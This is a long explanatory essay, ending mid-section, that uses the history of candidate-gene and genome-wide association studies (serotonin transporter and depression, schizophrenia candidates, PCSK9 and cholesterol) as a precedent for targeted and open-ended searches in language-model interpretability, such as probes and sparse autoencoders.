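# Candidate-gene and genome-wide studies as a precedent for interpretability research

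## Two ways to search a system with too many parts

Geneticists have looked for the inherited causes of common diseases in two ways. In a candidate-gene study, they pick a gene because its biology seems relevant to a disease, then test whether people with the disease tend to carry particular versions of it. In a genome-wide association study, or GWAS, they test hundreds of thousands to millions of places across a person's DNA without choosing a gene first. They relied on candidate genes first, and most of those findings did not replicate. The genome-wide scans gave reliable results that were hard to explain. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside AI models, now face a similar choice and can look at what happened when geneticists tried both.

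The choice comes up wherever a system has more parts than anyone can study one by one. A person's DNA differs from the standard reference sequence at about 5 million single letters, according to *Human Genomic Variation*, a fact sheet from the US National Human Genome Research Institute. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* reports about 100 million synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another, in a fruit fly's brain. Even a small language model has billions of weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

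A **targeted search** tests a part or concept that the researcher chose in advance because a hypothesis implies it matters. An **open-ended search** measures or tests every unit of a system. A targeted search requires few resources, and the hypothesis already offers an explanation for a positive result, but the search can find only what the researcher thought to look for. An open-ended search can find things nobody expected, but it needs far more data, and someone still has to work out what the results mean.

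Research on one speech disorder has used both methods. Fisher (2025), in *Genomic Investigations of Spoken and Written Language Abilities*, describes the KE family of London, in which relatives across three generations had severe trouble coordinating the mouth movements of speech. In the late 1990s researchers compared DNA markers in affected and unaffected relatives, with no particular gene in mind. This led them to a stretch of chromosome 7 and then to a previously unidentified gene, now called *FOXP2*. A related gene, *FOXP1*, then looked like a good candidate because its sequence is similar and some brain cells use both. But when researchers sequenced *FOXP1* in 49 children with the same kind of disorder, they found no damaging variants. Other researchers later found such variants in people with intellectual disability or autism, who also had severe language impairments, so researchers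 had been right to suspect that *FOXP1* was involved in language but had first tested the wrong group of patients.

Neuroscientists have mostly searched in the targeted way. Sprecher (2024) explains in *Disentangling how the brain is wired* that they did so because concentrating on specific neurons or synapses let them link a genetic mutation to a change in physiology or behaviour. The open-ended alternative is to build a connectome, a map of every neuron in all or part of a nervous system and the synapses between them.

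Even an open-ended search depends on earlier choices about what to measure. A GWAS mostly covers common variants and can miss rare ones. A connectome records wiring but not when neurons fire, which researchers must measure separately. "Open-ended" describes only how researchers treat the units they have chosen to measure.

### Genes, variants and traits

DNA is a long string written in four chemical letters, and one copy of the human genome is about 3 billion letters long. A gene is a stretch of DNA that holds the information for making a molecule the body uses, usually a protein. Humans have roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes, according to NHGRI's *Talking Glossary* (2022). A trait is a characteristic of a person, such as eye colour or height.

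A variant is a place in the genome where people differ. The most common kind is a difference of one letter, called a SNP (pronounced "snip") when at least 1% of people carry it. Most variants do nothing, but a few have drastic effects. In the KE family, a single G changed to an A swaps one building block of the FOXP2 protein, at the point where the protein normally binds DNA. All 15 affected relatives carried that change, and none of the unaffected ones did. Other variants fall between these extremes and slightly raise or lower a person's risk of a condition such as diabetes.

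Most studies of common disease look for the nudges, which show up only as statistical associations. A variant is associated with a disease if it is more or less frequent in people who have the disease than in people who do not. Suppose a geneticist tests 1,000 patients and 1,000 healthy people, and finds a variant in 300 of the patients and 250 of the healthy people. The odds of being a patient are 300 to 250, or 1.2, among carriers and 700 to 750, or about 0.93, among non-carriers. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an odds ratio of about 1.29, where 1 would mean no association. For a measured trait such as height, the geneticist tests whether carriers are taller or shorter on average than non-carriers.

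A variant can be associated with a disease without causing it. People inherit neighbouring stretches of DNA together, so a harmless variant may just sit near one that causes the disease. Ancestry can also create misleading associations. If a larger share of patients than of healthy volunteers descends from one population, variants more common in that population will look like risk factors. *Robust Findings From 25 Years of PTSD Genetics Research* points out that candidate-gene data alone cannot correct for this. Such studies typically measure one to ten variants, too few to estimate ancestry, whereas a GWAS measures enough to do so and adjust for it.

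### Inside a language model

When a language model processes the words "The capital of France is" and predicts "Paris" as the next word, each of its many layers computes a list of perhaps several thousand numbers for each word. These numbers are the model's **activations**. One can picture each list as a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. Whatever the model has computed so far about France, capitals and grammar has to be in those numbers.

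A **feature** is a direction or pattern in the activations that researchers take to represent one property of the input or the computation. For example, activations along one direction might be large when the text concerns France and small when it does not. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the number a network computes from the concept a person uses to describe it. This distinction is useful because the description is a guess about what the measured number represents.

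To look for France deliberately, a researcher can train a **probe**, a simple classifier that takes activations as input. The researcher collects sentences about France and sentences about other countries, records the activations for each, and fits a weighted sum of the activations that separates the two groups. If the probe also works on new sentences, the activations contain information about France. A probe is a tool for targeted search, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) notes that it can only detect concepts that somebody has already thought of.

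A **sparse autoencoder** starts without a concept. It is a small, separate network trained to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few entries from a very large learned list, called a dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used one on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model made by the AI company Anthropic. Write $x$ for the list of activations at one word. The first half of the network, the encoder, computes how strongly each dictionary entry $i$ is present:

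$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W^{enc}_{i} \cdot x + b^{enc}_{i}\right)$$

Here $W^{enc}_{i}$ and $b^{enc}_{i}$ are numbers fixed by training, and ReLU turns any negative result into zero, so that an entry is either absent or present to some positive degree. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum of the $F$ entries in the dictionary:

$$\hat{x} = b^{dec} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, W^{dec}_{i}$$

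Each $W^{dec}_{i}$ is one entry, a direction in the space of activations, and $b^{dec}$ is a constant starting point. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible, on average over many words of text:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\,\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\,\lVert W^{dec}_{i}\rVert_2\right]$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity term, which penalizes every entry in use, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Multiplying by the length of the entry, $\lVert W^{dec}_{i}\rVert_2$, prevents training from lowering the penalty by shrinking the $f_i$ and lengthening the entries to match, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged.

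To use invented numbers, the result for the sentence about France might be 6 times entry 4,012, plus 4 times entry 90,377, plus 1 times entry 551, with every other entry at zero. In the dictionaries of Templeton and colleagues, the largest of which had about 34 million entries, fewer than 300 were active on an average word. The entries are numbered but have no names, so a researcher or another language model names one by reading the passages that activate it most strongly and looking for what they share. One entry in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to sights as different as the Sistine Chapel, the Golden Gate Bridge and the Eiffel Tower, so the team labelled it as popular tourist attractions. Someone planning probes for a sentence about Paris might well not have thought to include one for tourist attractions.

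Neither tool shows that the model uses what it contains. To show that, a researcher needs an **intervention**, which means removing, replacing or amplifying a component to see what else changes. Sharkey and colleagues give an example with capitals. A researcher runs the model on "The capital of Italy is", saves some of the activations, and pastes them into the run on "The capital of France is". If the model now answers "Rome", the pasted activations carried something that determines the answer. Geneticists do much the same when they knock out, or inactivate, a gene in a mouse. Interventions suit either kind of search, because a researcher can alter one component chosen on a hunch or alter each one in turn.

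Interpretability researchers describe the two searches in their own terms. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish "reverse engineering", which starts from components and looks for their roles, from "concept-based" work, which starts from a role and looks for the components that fill it. Peng and colleagues distinguish tasks by whether concepts are the input or the output. "Is this name a basketball player's?" takes a known concept as input, while "What does the model represent when it adds two numbers?" should return concepts as output. They think sparse autoencoders are much better suited to tasks that return concepts, a view that depends on the method's mixed record so far.

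### Three questions about any finding

Open-ended search can produce many false positives. If a geneticist tests a million variants that have nothing to do with a disease, and accepts any result that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time, about 50,000 variants will pass. The usual GWAS threshold is therefore 0.00000005, which is 5% divided by a million. Candidate-gene studies generally kept to 5%, as a comparison in *The Contribution of Genetic Modifiers to Ovarian Cancer Risk* shows.

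A targeted search can give unreliable results even though it tests few candidates. Fisher describes candidate-gene researchers who tried several ways of classifying people or grouping their DNA without adjusting for the extra attempts. Their samples were often only tens of people, so statistical power, the probability of detecting an effect of a given size if it is real, was low. Low power also makes positive results less trustworthy. If 10 of 100 candidate genes truly matter, researchers with 80% power and a 5% significance threshold would detect 8 of them, along with 4 or 5 false positives. At 20% power they would detect only 2, with the same number of false positives, so most of the published discoveries would be wrong.

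Language models allow a stricter check, because a researcher can run the same analysis on an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. Analyses that were standard at the time identified brain regions that predicted social emotions. According to the paper, probes, sparse autoencoders and even some causal analyses can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

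A result can pass every statistical check and still be misinterpreted. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish information that is present in a system from information that the system uses. Researchers can read the category of a seen object from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people will categorise the object. Likewise, a probe that finds information about France in a language model doesn't show whether the model uses it. Interventions reduce this uncertainty but don't remove it. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing one song region stops the bird singing properly, while permanent damage to the region causes only a temporary deficit. The sudden silencing disrupted downstream circuits, so its effect didn't reliably show what the region itself does. Language models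 can also compensate for a missing part, which makes the part look less important than it is.

Naming a dictionary entry is also difficult. Templeton and colleagues checked that when an entry was strongly active, the concept in its label was in the text, and that changing the entry changed the model's behaviour to match. They had more trouble measuring how reliably an entry becomes active when the concept appears. An entry labelled "France" might be inactive for many of the sentences about France.

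Whether a finding is useful depends on the purpose and the alternatives. A genetic variant that helps predict who will fall ill may not help identify a drug target, and vice versa. Someone who wants a language model to talk about Paris can find the right direction in its activations and amplify it, or can type "talk about Paris". Unless amplifying the direction works better than typing the prompt in some way, the direction may have no practical value for that job, even if it is real and correctly understood. Conversely, people can use a reliable predictor long before anyone understands why it works.

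### What a precedent can contribute

Interpretability researchers have had little time to find out which of their results will last. Geneticists have had longer, and they have applied both kinds of search to the same traits and compared the results. Such comparisons show how a search can go wrong while the people running it think it is going well. Fisher reports one for dyslexia, in which a GWAS with 51,800 cases and more than a million controls identified 42 regions of the genome. None of the common variants reported in earlier small studies of reading and language was among them.

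There is some evidence that fields repeat each other's mistakes. Hu and colleagues argue that research on image-recognition networks followed the path of neuroscience quite closely. In both fields, researchers began with single units that responded to recognisable things, such as faces, and treated those units as the explanation. Later experiments on the brain confirmed that face-selective neurons play a causal part in perceiving faces, but did not establish what computation they perform. Researchers studying artificial networks found that a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to how much it mattered for the task, although altering some of the interpretable units did change the network's output.

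Still, the argument from genetics to language models is an analogy, and such analogies fail in particular places. *The Omnigenic Model As Metaphor For Life* (2018), an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, drew on genetics to advise psychiatrists to stop looking for "the ten causes" of depression and to find ways of dealing with very many. The essay conceded that the comparison is inexact, because multiple sclerosis explains very little of the variation in depression across a population but accounts for almost the whole illness in a few patients. Interpretability researchers can learn from the history of genetics which errors to check for, but only experiments on language models can show whether a given behaviour depends on three components or thirty thousand.

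## The serotonin transporter gene and depression

Depression runs in families. *The Genetics of Major Depression* (Flint and Kendler, 2014) puts its heritability at 37%, based on twin studies, meaning that genetic differences account for roughly that share of the variation in people's susceptibility to the illness. In the 1990s geneticists had no affordable way to scan whole genomes for the variants responsible, so they tested candidate genes, and the serotonin transporter gene came to be the one they tested most often.

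### Why the gene was a reasonable choice

Neurons signal to one another by releasing chemicals such as serotonin. The serotonin transporter is a protein that ends the signal by taking the serotonin back up. Prozac and related antidepressants block the transporter. Ogilvie and Harmar (1997), in *Association between the serotonin transporter gene and affective disorder*, reviewed other reasons to suspect that serotonin was involved in depression. Depressed patients had low levels of a substance that the body produces when it breaks serotonin down. Researchers could also lower the mood of people who had recovered from depression by depriving them of tryptophan, which the body uses to make serotonin.

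One team sequenced the protein-coding part of the gene in patients with mood disorders and found nothing that would alter the protein. Researchers then studied the nearby DNA that controls how actively cells use the gene. A repetitive stretch there, called **5-HTTLPR**, comes in a long form of 528 letters and a short form of 484. Everyone has two copies of the gene, so a person can have two long forms, two short forms or one of each. In laboratory tests, the long form produced about three times as much gene activity as the short one, and cells grown from people with a short copy took up less serotonin.

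The biological evidence was less clear about which form of the gene should increase the risk of depression. Drugs that block the transporter relieve depression, so people who make less of it might be protected. But other studies had found reduced serotonin uptake in depressed patients, which suggested that making less of it might increase the risk. Researchers could therefore have explained an association with either form.

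The first associations were reported in 1996. Lesch, Bengel and colleagues, in *Association of anxiety-related traits with a polymorphism in the serotonin transporter gene*, studied 505 people and calculated that the variant accounted for 3 to 4% of the variation in anxiety-related personality traits. Collier, Stöber and colleagues, in *A novel functional polymorphism within the promoter of the serotonin transporter gene*, compared 454 patients who had depression or bipolar disorder with 570 controls. The short form made up 50% of patients' copies of the gene and 45% of controls' in London, 45% and 43% in Milan, and 47% and 40% in Würzburg. None of these differences was significant on its own, but together they gave an odds ratio of 1.23 and a p-value of 0.03, meaning that chance would produce a difference at least that large about 3% of the time if there were no real association.

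Meanwhile, other researchers tested a second repetitive stretch inside the same gene. A rare form with nine repeats was unusually common in Scottish patients. Several other groups found an excess of the twelve-repeat form, and a German group found no association. Ogilvie and Harmar suggested that both forms might lie near another variant that affected the risk of depression. That was possible, but it allowed quite different results to count as evidence that the gene was involved.

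### Genes and stressful events

By the early 2000s, some groups had confirmed the association between 5-HTTLPR and depression, but others had not. To explain the disagreement, Caspi and colleagues (2003) proposed in *Influence of Life Stress on Depression* that the short form might make people vulnerable to stress, and so have no effect on those who had experienced little of it. They cited supporting experiments. Mice lacking one or both working copies of the gene were more fearful under stress but otherwise normal. Monkeys with the short form showed reduced serotonin activity only if they had grown up in stressful conditions. In brain scans of people with a short copy, the amygdala, a region involved in processing threats, responded more strongly to fearful images.

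To test the idea, the team used a study that had followed 1,037 children in Dunedin, New Zealand, from the age of 3. They had DNA from 847 white participants: 147 with two short copies, 435 with one and 265 with none. At 26 the participants reported which of 14 kinds of stressful event, such as losing a job or a relationship, they had experienced since turning 21. An interviewer assessed them for depression in the past year, and 17% met the criteria. The analysis fitted an equation of this form, with an adjustment for sex:

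$$\text{depression} = b_0 + b_1 G + b_2 E + b_3\,(G \times E)$$

Here $G$ is the person's genotype, meaning the forms of the gene they carry, and $E$ is the number of events. If $b_3$ differs from zero, the effect of stress depends on genotype, which geneticists call a gene-by-environment interaction.

Genotype had no significant effect on the diagnosis by itself, but the interaction looked promising. Among people who had experienced at least four events, 33% of those with a short copy had become depressed, against 17% of those with two long copies. The team also checked whether the events were merely a sign of some other inherited risk. If they were, the interaction between genotype and events should also have "predicted" depression at 18 and 21, before the events happened, but it did not.

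The evidence was weaker than these percentages suggest. Only 29 people had two long copies and four or more events, so 17% amounts to about five people. Five more cases among them would have erased the difference. The team tested the interaction seven times. Six tests used recent events, with a different outcome each time: symptoms, worsening symptoms, diagnosis, new diagnoses, suicidal thoughts or attempts, and reports from acquaintances. The seventh used childhood maltreatment instead of recent events. Four of the seven p-values were about 0.05, and all seven tests were on the same people, so they were not independent confirmations.

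Caspi and colleagues wrote that it was premature to discuss clinical uses before anyone had replicated the result. They also suggested that candidate-gene findings might fail to replicate because people in different samples had experienced different amounts of stress, and that some disorders might come from a few genes with conditional effects rather than many with small effects. Their paper had more than 8,000 citations by July 2018. *Candidate Gene–Environment Interaction Research* (Dick, 2015) describes an exponential increase in such studies.

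In 2009 Neil Risch and colleagues pooled 14 studies of 5-HTTLPR, stressful events and depression, covering about 14,000 people. They obtained original data, some of it unpublished, on 10,943 participants and applied the definitions and methods of the 2003 study, according to NIMH's *Much Touted Depression Risk Gene May Not Add to Risk After All*. People with one stressful event had a 30% higher risk of depression, and those with three had about three times the risk, as NEJM Clinician reported. The short form did not raise the risk, either alone or in combination with stress.

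Munafò and colleagues also found no interaction, but they had usable data from only 5 of the 15 qualifying studies. Critics added that both analyses left out childhood maltreatment, which Caspi and colleagues had tested. Later groups pooled more studies and reached opposite conclusions. The figures below come from *The serotonin theory of depression*, a review of reviews, and *Individual biological sensitivity to environmental influences*. An odds ratio of 1 would mean that genotype makes no difference to the effect of stress.

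| Pooled analysis | Studies or data sets | People | Interaction of 5-HTTLPR with stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risch and colleagues, 2009 | 14 | about 14,000 | none found |
| Karg and colleagues, 2011 | 54 | 40,749 | found |
| Sharpley and colleagues, 2014 | 81 | 55,269 | found, p = 0.0000009 |
| Bleys and colleagues, 2018 | 51 | 51,449 | found, odds ratio 1.18 (1.09 to 1.28) |
| Culverhouse and colleagues, 2018 | 31 | 38,802 | none found, odds ratio 1.05 (0.91 to 1.21) |

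The methods explain much of the disagreement. Sharpley and colleagues combined the p-values of published studies. If researchers publish only their positive results, a combined p-value becomes tiny even when there is no effect. The result from Culverhouse and colleagues is more trustworthy. They published their protocol before starting and invited every group that had worked on the question, along with groups that had suitable unpublished data. Each group then ran the same analysis script on its own data. The analysis included childhood maltreatment, which addressed the critics' complaint about the 2009 analyses.

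### The test of 2019

Border and colleagues (2019) extended the question from one variant to all the commonly studied candidate genes for depression. They searched the medical literature for genes that researchers had tested for a link with depression at least ten times between 1991 and 2016, and found 18. The serotonin transporter gene was the most studied, and 5-HTTLPR alone featured in 38% of the studies. For 16 of the genes, most of the research had focused on one variant.

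They tested these variants in samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people. The data came from the UK Biobank, a health study of about half a million British volunteers, and from an international GWAS of depression. The team preregistered the analysis, publicly recording their plan before running it. They used eight measures of depression, including lifetime diagnosis, current severity and number of episodes. They also tested whether each variant interacted with childhood trauma, adult trauma, recent trauma, social deprivation or a stressful trigger for the depression.

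They set a deliberately lenient threshold for significance, dividing 0.05 by the 16 variants (about 0.003) without correcting further for the many outcomes and models. Even so, only one variant passed. Each copy of one form of *COMT*, a gene involved in breaking down dopamine, was associated with current severity scores 1.7% lower. Detecting an effect that small reliably would take more than 100,000 people. The result may also be due to chance, since 16 variants and eight outcomes make about 128 tests, of which about 0.4 would pass by chance on average. None of the interactions passed, although every measure of adversity strongly predicted depression.

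A gene contains many variants, and earlier researchers might have picked the right gene but the wrong variant. Border and colleagues therefore combined the evidence from all the common variants in and around each gene. *DRD2*, which specifies a dopamine receptor, was strongly associated with depression in the international data, with a p-value of about 0.0000005. But it showed no significant association with any of the UK Biobank measures, and the team could not tell why. They then compared the 18 candidate genes as a group with all other genes and found that the candidates had no stronger association with depression.

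A negative result means little if the test could not have detected a real effect. As a positive control, Border and colleagues took the 16 strongest associations from the international GWAS and looked for them in the UK Biobank, using a measure of lifetime diagnosis with about 30,000 cases and 85,000 controls. Three of the 16 passed the same threshold of 0.003, which was within the range of 2 to 7 that they expected given the power for each variant. The effects were so small that, even in a sample of this size, the median power was 14%.

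The control also shows that the study could easily have missed a candidate variant with an effect as small as those GWAS usually finds. But candidate-gene researchers had reported much larger effects, which the study had more than 99.99% power to detect. Border and colleagues therefore ruled out the reported effects, but not every possible influence of the 18 genes.

### How small studies produced so many positive results

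Duncan and Keller (2011) reviewed 103 studies of candidate genes and environments in psychiatry from the decade after 2000. The median sample was 345 people, and 65% of the studies reported positive results. The strongest variant in the largest GWAS of depression before 2019 had an odds ratio of 1.044. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance threshold, researchers would need about 34,100 people, half of them depressed. With 345 people, the chance is about 6%, barely above the 5% chance of a significant result if the variant had no effect. Interactions between genes and environments usually require even larger samples.

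How far low power weakens a positive result depends on how plausible the hypothesis was to begin with. Suppose researchers test a large number of hypotheses, of which a share $\pi$, the prior, is true. With power $w$, they get significant results for a share $\pi w$ of all the hypotheses, and these are correct. With a threshold $\alpha$, they also get significant results for a share $(1-\pi)\alpha$, and these are false. The probability that a significant result is true is therefore:

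$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{significant}) = \frac{\pi w}{\pi w + (1-\pi)\alpha}$$

As an illustration, take a prior of 1 in 1,000, power of 6% and a threshold of 0.05:

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.06}{0.001 \times 0.06 + 0.999 \times 0.05} = \frac{0.00006}{0.05001} \approx 0.0012$$

That is about 0.1%. In 100,000 such tests, researchers would detect 6 of the 100 real effects and report 4,995 false ones alongside them.

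These inputs are illustrative, and the prior is the hardest to defend. Flint and Kendler note that thousands of variants probably contribute to depression and that the brain uses about 18,000 genes, so some candidates may well have a tiny effect. Even a prior of 1 in 10 raises the answer to only 12%.

The same formula is simpler in terms of odds:

$$\text{odds after a significant result} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{w}{\alpha}$$

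A significant result multiplies the odds that the hypothesis is true by 16 at 80% power, but by only 1.2 at 6% power. Ten independent positive studies in a row, each with 6% power, would raise the odds only about sixfold.

Small studies also exaggerate the effects they detect. With 345 people, the estimated odds ratio has to be above about 1.35 or below 0.74 to pass the 5% threshold. If the true value is 1.044, every significant estimate is far from it, and about one in five points in the wrong direction. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Anyone who plans a replication around the inflated figure will recruit too few people. Similarly, the average odds ratio in the pooled analyses that Flint and Kendler collected was 1.15, but it was 1.35 in those with significant results. For 5-HTTLPR, five pooled analyses gave odds ratios between 1.05 and 1.20, and the one with the fewest people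 gave the highest.

The formula applies only if researchers run one test and report it. In practice they could choose among several definitions of depression, several kinds of stress and several ways of grouping genotypes. Five independent tests at the 5% threshold give a 23% chance of at least one false positive. Border and colleagues ran about 40 analyses on each variant, and for 12 of the 16 variants at least one had a p-value below 0.05. For 5-HTTLPR, that analysis tested whether genotype and social deprivation interact in predicting the number of depressive episodes (p = 0.041). A researcher who ran all the analyses and reported only the one with the lowest p-value for each variant could have published a "significant" finding for each of those 12.

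Differences in ancestry between patients and controls may have added false positives, because the short form makes up about 42% of copies of the gene among white people and 77% among Asian people.

Journals and authors then selected from the results. In Duncan and Keller's review, 96% of the studies that reported a new interaction had a significant result, compared with 27% of replication attempts. With power as low as 6%, only about 6% of tests would give significant results even if every hypothesis were correct. Replications without a significant result also had larger samples than those with one, the opposite of what one would expect if the effects were real. Many of the studies were also not independent. *Vulnerability or Sensitivity to the Environment*, a review of 315 papers on gene-by-environment interactions, found that about 70% used samples that also appeared in other reports.

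Some editors responded. In *Editorial Policy on Candidate Gene Association and Candidate Gene-by-Environment Interaction Studies*, Hewitt (2011) told contributors to the journal *Behavior Genetics* that many of the findings published in the past decade were probably "wrong or misleading". Yet Border and colleagues found that the number of candidate-gene papers on depression had not fallen by 2016.

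### The defenders' replies

Defenders of the candidate genes argued that large studies measure depression badly. A small study can interview each participant at length, while the UK Biobank relied on questionnaires, and errors in diagnosis could hide a real effect. To test this, Border and colleagues simulated an effect with a relative risk of about 1.16, which a study of 1,000 people would have a 50% chance of detecting, and added errors to the data. Even when a coin toss decided half of the diagnoses and half of the reports of trauma, a sample the size of theirs had almost 100% power to detect the effect. In the real data, childhood trauma raised the odds of a depression diagnosis by a factor of 1.66, so the questionnaires were good enough to detect a strong cause. The interaction of 5-HTTLPR with childhood trauma had an odds ratio of 0.99, where 1 means no interaction. Stricter definitions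 of depression did not change the results.

Another reply was that genome-wide studies had left out the variants in question. This was a fair complaint, because GWAS chips measure single-letter differences (SNPs), and 5-HTTLPR is a repeat. Border and colleagues used two other data sets, in which researchers had measured both SNPs and repeats, to learn which patterns of neighbouring SNPs go with the long and short forms. They then used these patterns to infer each UK Biobank participant's genotype. For the four repeats they inferred this way, the genotypes were right at least 92% of the time. A related complaint was that genome-wide studies use such strict p-value thresholds that they miss real effects. Border and colleagues addressed this with their lenient threshold of 0.003.

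The argument about neglected environments is harder to settle, because there is always another environment to test. Border and colleagues tested five, and Culverhouse and colleagues tested both narrow and broad definitions of stress. Defenders have also proposed narrower conditions. *Financial difficulties but not other types of recent negative life events* reports an interaction with money troubles alone. *Time moderates the interplay between 5-HTTLPR and stress on depression risk* pooled 22 studies and found the interaction only for chronic stress, and only when researchers assessed depression within a year of its end. But when the studies were divided by the one-year limit alone, the two groups did not differ significantly, and the pooled studies came from the same literature whose selective reporting is in question. Nobody has shown that these narrower claims are false, but researchers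 proposed them to explain conflicting results, and a convincing test would need a large new sample and a plan fixed in advance.

The letter *Conceptual Issues in Psychiatric Gene-Environment Interaction Research* offers a more ambitious defence, that supposed risk variants are often "plasticity" variants, which make people more responsive to both good and bad environments. This could explain why the short form has no effect on average. But it also implies that carriers should suffer more than others from trauma, and Border and colleagues found no sign of that.

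### The schizophrenia candidates

Schizophrenia researchers had also studied candidate genes. By late 2009 a database of their work listed 1,406 candidate-gene papers on more than 700 genes. *Evaluating historical candidate genes for schizophrenia* (Farrell, Werge and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 25 of the most prominent genes. Researchers had chosen eight of them because of how psychiatric drugs work and eleven because they lay in a region of the genome suspected of a link to schizophrenia. They had some reason to hope this would work, since candidate-gene studies had already linked *APOE* to Alzheimer's disease. But one form of *APOE* multiplies the risk of Alzheimer's by 3.7, and no common variant has nearly as large an effect on the risk of schizophrenia.

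Farrell and colleagues checked the 25 genes against the largest GWAS of schizophrenia then available, which had about 34,000 cases. The GWAS did not support 21 of them. Two of the other four, *NOTCH4* and *TNF*, lie in a region where people inherit thousands of associated variants together, so the signal may come from a neighbouring gene. The remaining two were *DRD2*, which encodes the receptor that antipsychotic drugs block, and *GRM3*. Researchers had used the drug-based hypothesis to pick genes with real associations, but their candidate-gene studies could not detect them. When Farrell and colleagues pooled those older studies, neither gene showed a clear association.

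The original studies often reported that a variant raised the risk by more than half, and for five genes they reported that the risk more than doubled. In the GWAS, even a 15% increase was unusually large. Farrell and colleagues calculated that a study of 1,000 patients and 1,000 controls would have 0.03% power to detect a 15% increase at the genome-wide threshold. At the 5% threshold that the older studies used, the same study would have slightly over 50% power, but it would also let through one in twenty of the variants that have no effect.

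Some researchers continued to defend individual genes. Farrell and colleagues asked specialists to rate 12 candidates that they had introduced or championed, and the specialists considered five very likely to affect the risk of schizophrenia. Genetic evidence supported only *DRD2*. Several specialists argued that laboratory findings about a gene's biology could make up for weak statistical evidence. One such candidate, *AKT1*, was introduced in 2004 with extensive work on mice and a p-value of 0.05, uncorrected for the five variants tested.

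Farrell and colleagues rejected that argument, and their figures support them. By their count, between a third and two thirds of human genes could plausibly interest a neuroscientist. A false positive in a random gene will therefore often have a good biological explanation. Researchers who use that explanation to support the statistical result, and the result to support the explanation, have no independent evidence for either.

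Johnson and colleagues (2017) tested whether researchers had chosen the right genes but the wrong variants within them. They scored all the common variants in the most-studied schizophrenia genes and compared these genes, as a group, with sets of genes that nobody had proposed as candidates. The candidate genes were no more strongly associated with schizophrenia than the other sets. A few candidates had significant associations, but a large number of the other genes had stronger ones.

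## PCSK9 and cholesterol, a targeted search that worked

Most candidate genes for depression and schizophrenia failed, but concentrated research on one cholesterol gene, *PCSK9*, led to drugs that prevent heart attacks. Researchers looked for mutations in the gene first in people with very high cholesterol and then in people with very low cholesterol.

Blood carries much of its cholesterol in particles called low-density lipoprotein, or LDL. Liver cells remove these particles using a surface protein called the LDL receptor. If too much LDL stays in the blood, cholesterol builds up in the walls of the arteries and can cause coronary heart disease, including heart attacks. In some families, a parent with very high LDL passes the condition on to about half of their children. By the late 1990s, geneticists knew of two genes that could be responsible. *LDLR* encodes the receptor, and *APOB* encodes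 the part of the LDL particle that the receptor binds. But in some families neither gene was the cause.

### From families to a gene

Varret, Rabès and colleagues (1999), in *A third major locus for autosomal dominant hypercholesterolemia maps to 1p34.1-p32*, studied 13 such families, including a large French one. As in the search for *FOXP2*, they looked for DNA markers that relatives inherited together with the condition, a method called linkage analysis. Geneticists express the strength of the evidence as a lod score:

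$$\text{lod} = \log_{10}\frac{P(\text{inheritance pattern} \mid \text{marker next to the gene})}{P(\text{inheritance pattern} \mid \text{marker unrelated to the gene})}$$

In the simplest case, a child who inherits the disease always inherits the affected parent's version of a marker next to the gene, but inherits an unrelated marker only half the time. Each child who fits the pattern therefore doubles the ratio. Ten such children give a ratio of about 1,000 and a lod score of 3, the usual threshold. Varret and colleagues obtained a score of 3.13 for a region of chromosome 1. They also considered four candidate genes nearby, but all four lay outside the region.

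Meanwhile, a laboratory in Montreal was looking for relatives of an enzyme that helps regulate cholesterol and fatty acids. Seidah (2021) recalls in *The PCSK9 discovery, an inactive protease with varied functions* that the team found a new protein, which the liver produced in unusually large amounts. A drug company had already found part of the same protein in dying brain cells and named it after them. When the Montreal team checked the gene's position, they realised it was close to the region linked to high cholesterol, and they began working with the French group.

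In *Mutations in PCSK9 cause autosomal dominant hypercholesterolemia*, Abifadel, Varret and colleagues (2003) tested 29 people in a second large French family and obtained a lod score of 4.26, a likelihood ratio of about 18,000 to 1 in favor of linkage. The linked region contained 41 genes, including *PCSK9*. All 12 affected relatives had a single-letter change in this gene that altered its protein, as did one relative whose cholesterol was only moderately high. None of 100 unrelated controls had the change.

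In the family from the 1999 study, everyone the researchers had counted as affected carried the same mutation except one man, and they concluded that they had misclassified him. His DNA had set one boundary of the 1999 region, which is why that region lay beside *PCSK9* and did not include it.

The two families shared a stretch of DNA around the mutation, so they probably had a common ancestor and did not count as independent discoveries. The mutation followed the disease through the family, but this was weak evidence because a harmless mutation in any of the other 40 genes could have done the same. Stronger evidence came from a different *PCSK9* mutation in another family, where one member had died of a heart attack at 49. In 2004, two groups in Utah and Norway found a third mutation.

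### People with very low cholesterol

Abifadel and colleagues could not tell whether the mutations made the protein more active or less. Experiments soon suggested that they made it more active, because mice made to produce extra PCSK9 lost LDL receptors from their livers. The protein binds to the receptor and directs it to the part of the cell that breaks proteins down, so the receptor cannot return to the surface to collect more LDL. If the mutations in the French families did make the protein more active, mutations that disabled it should lower LDL.

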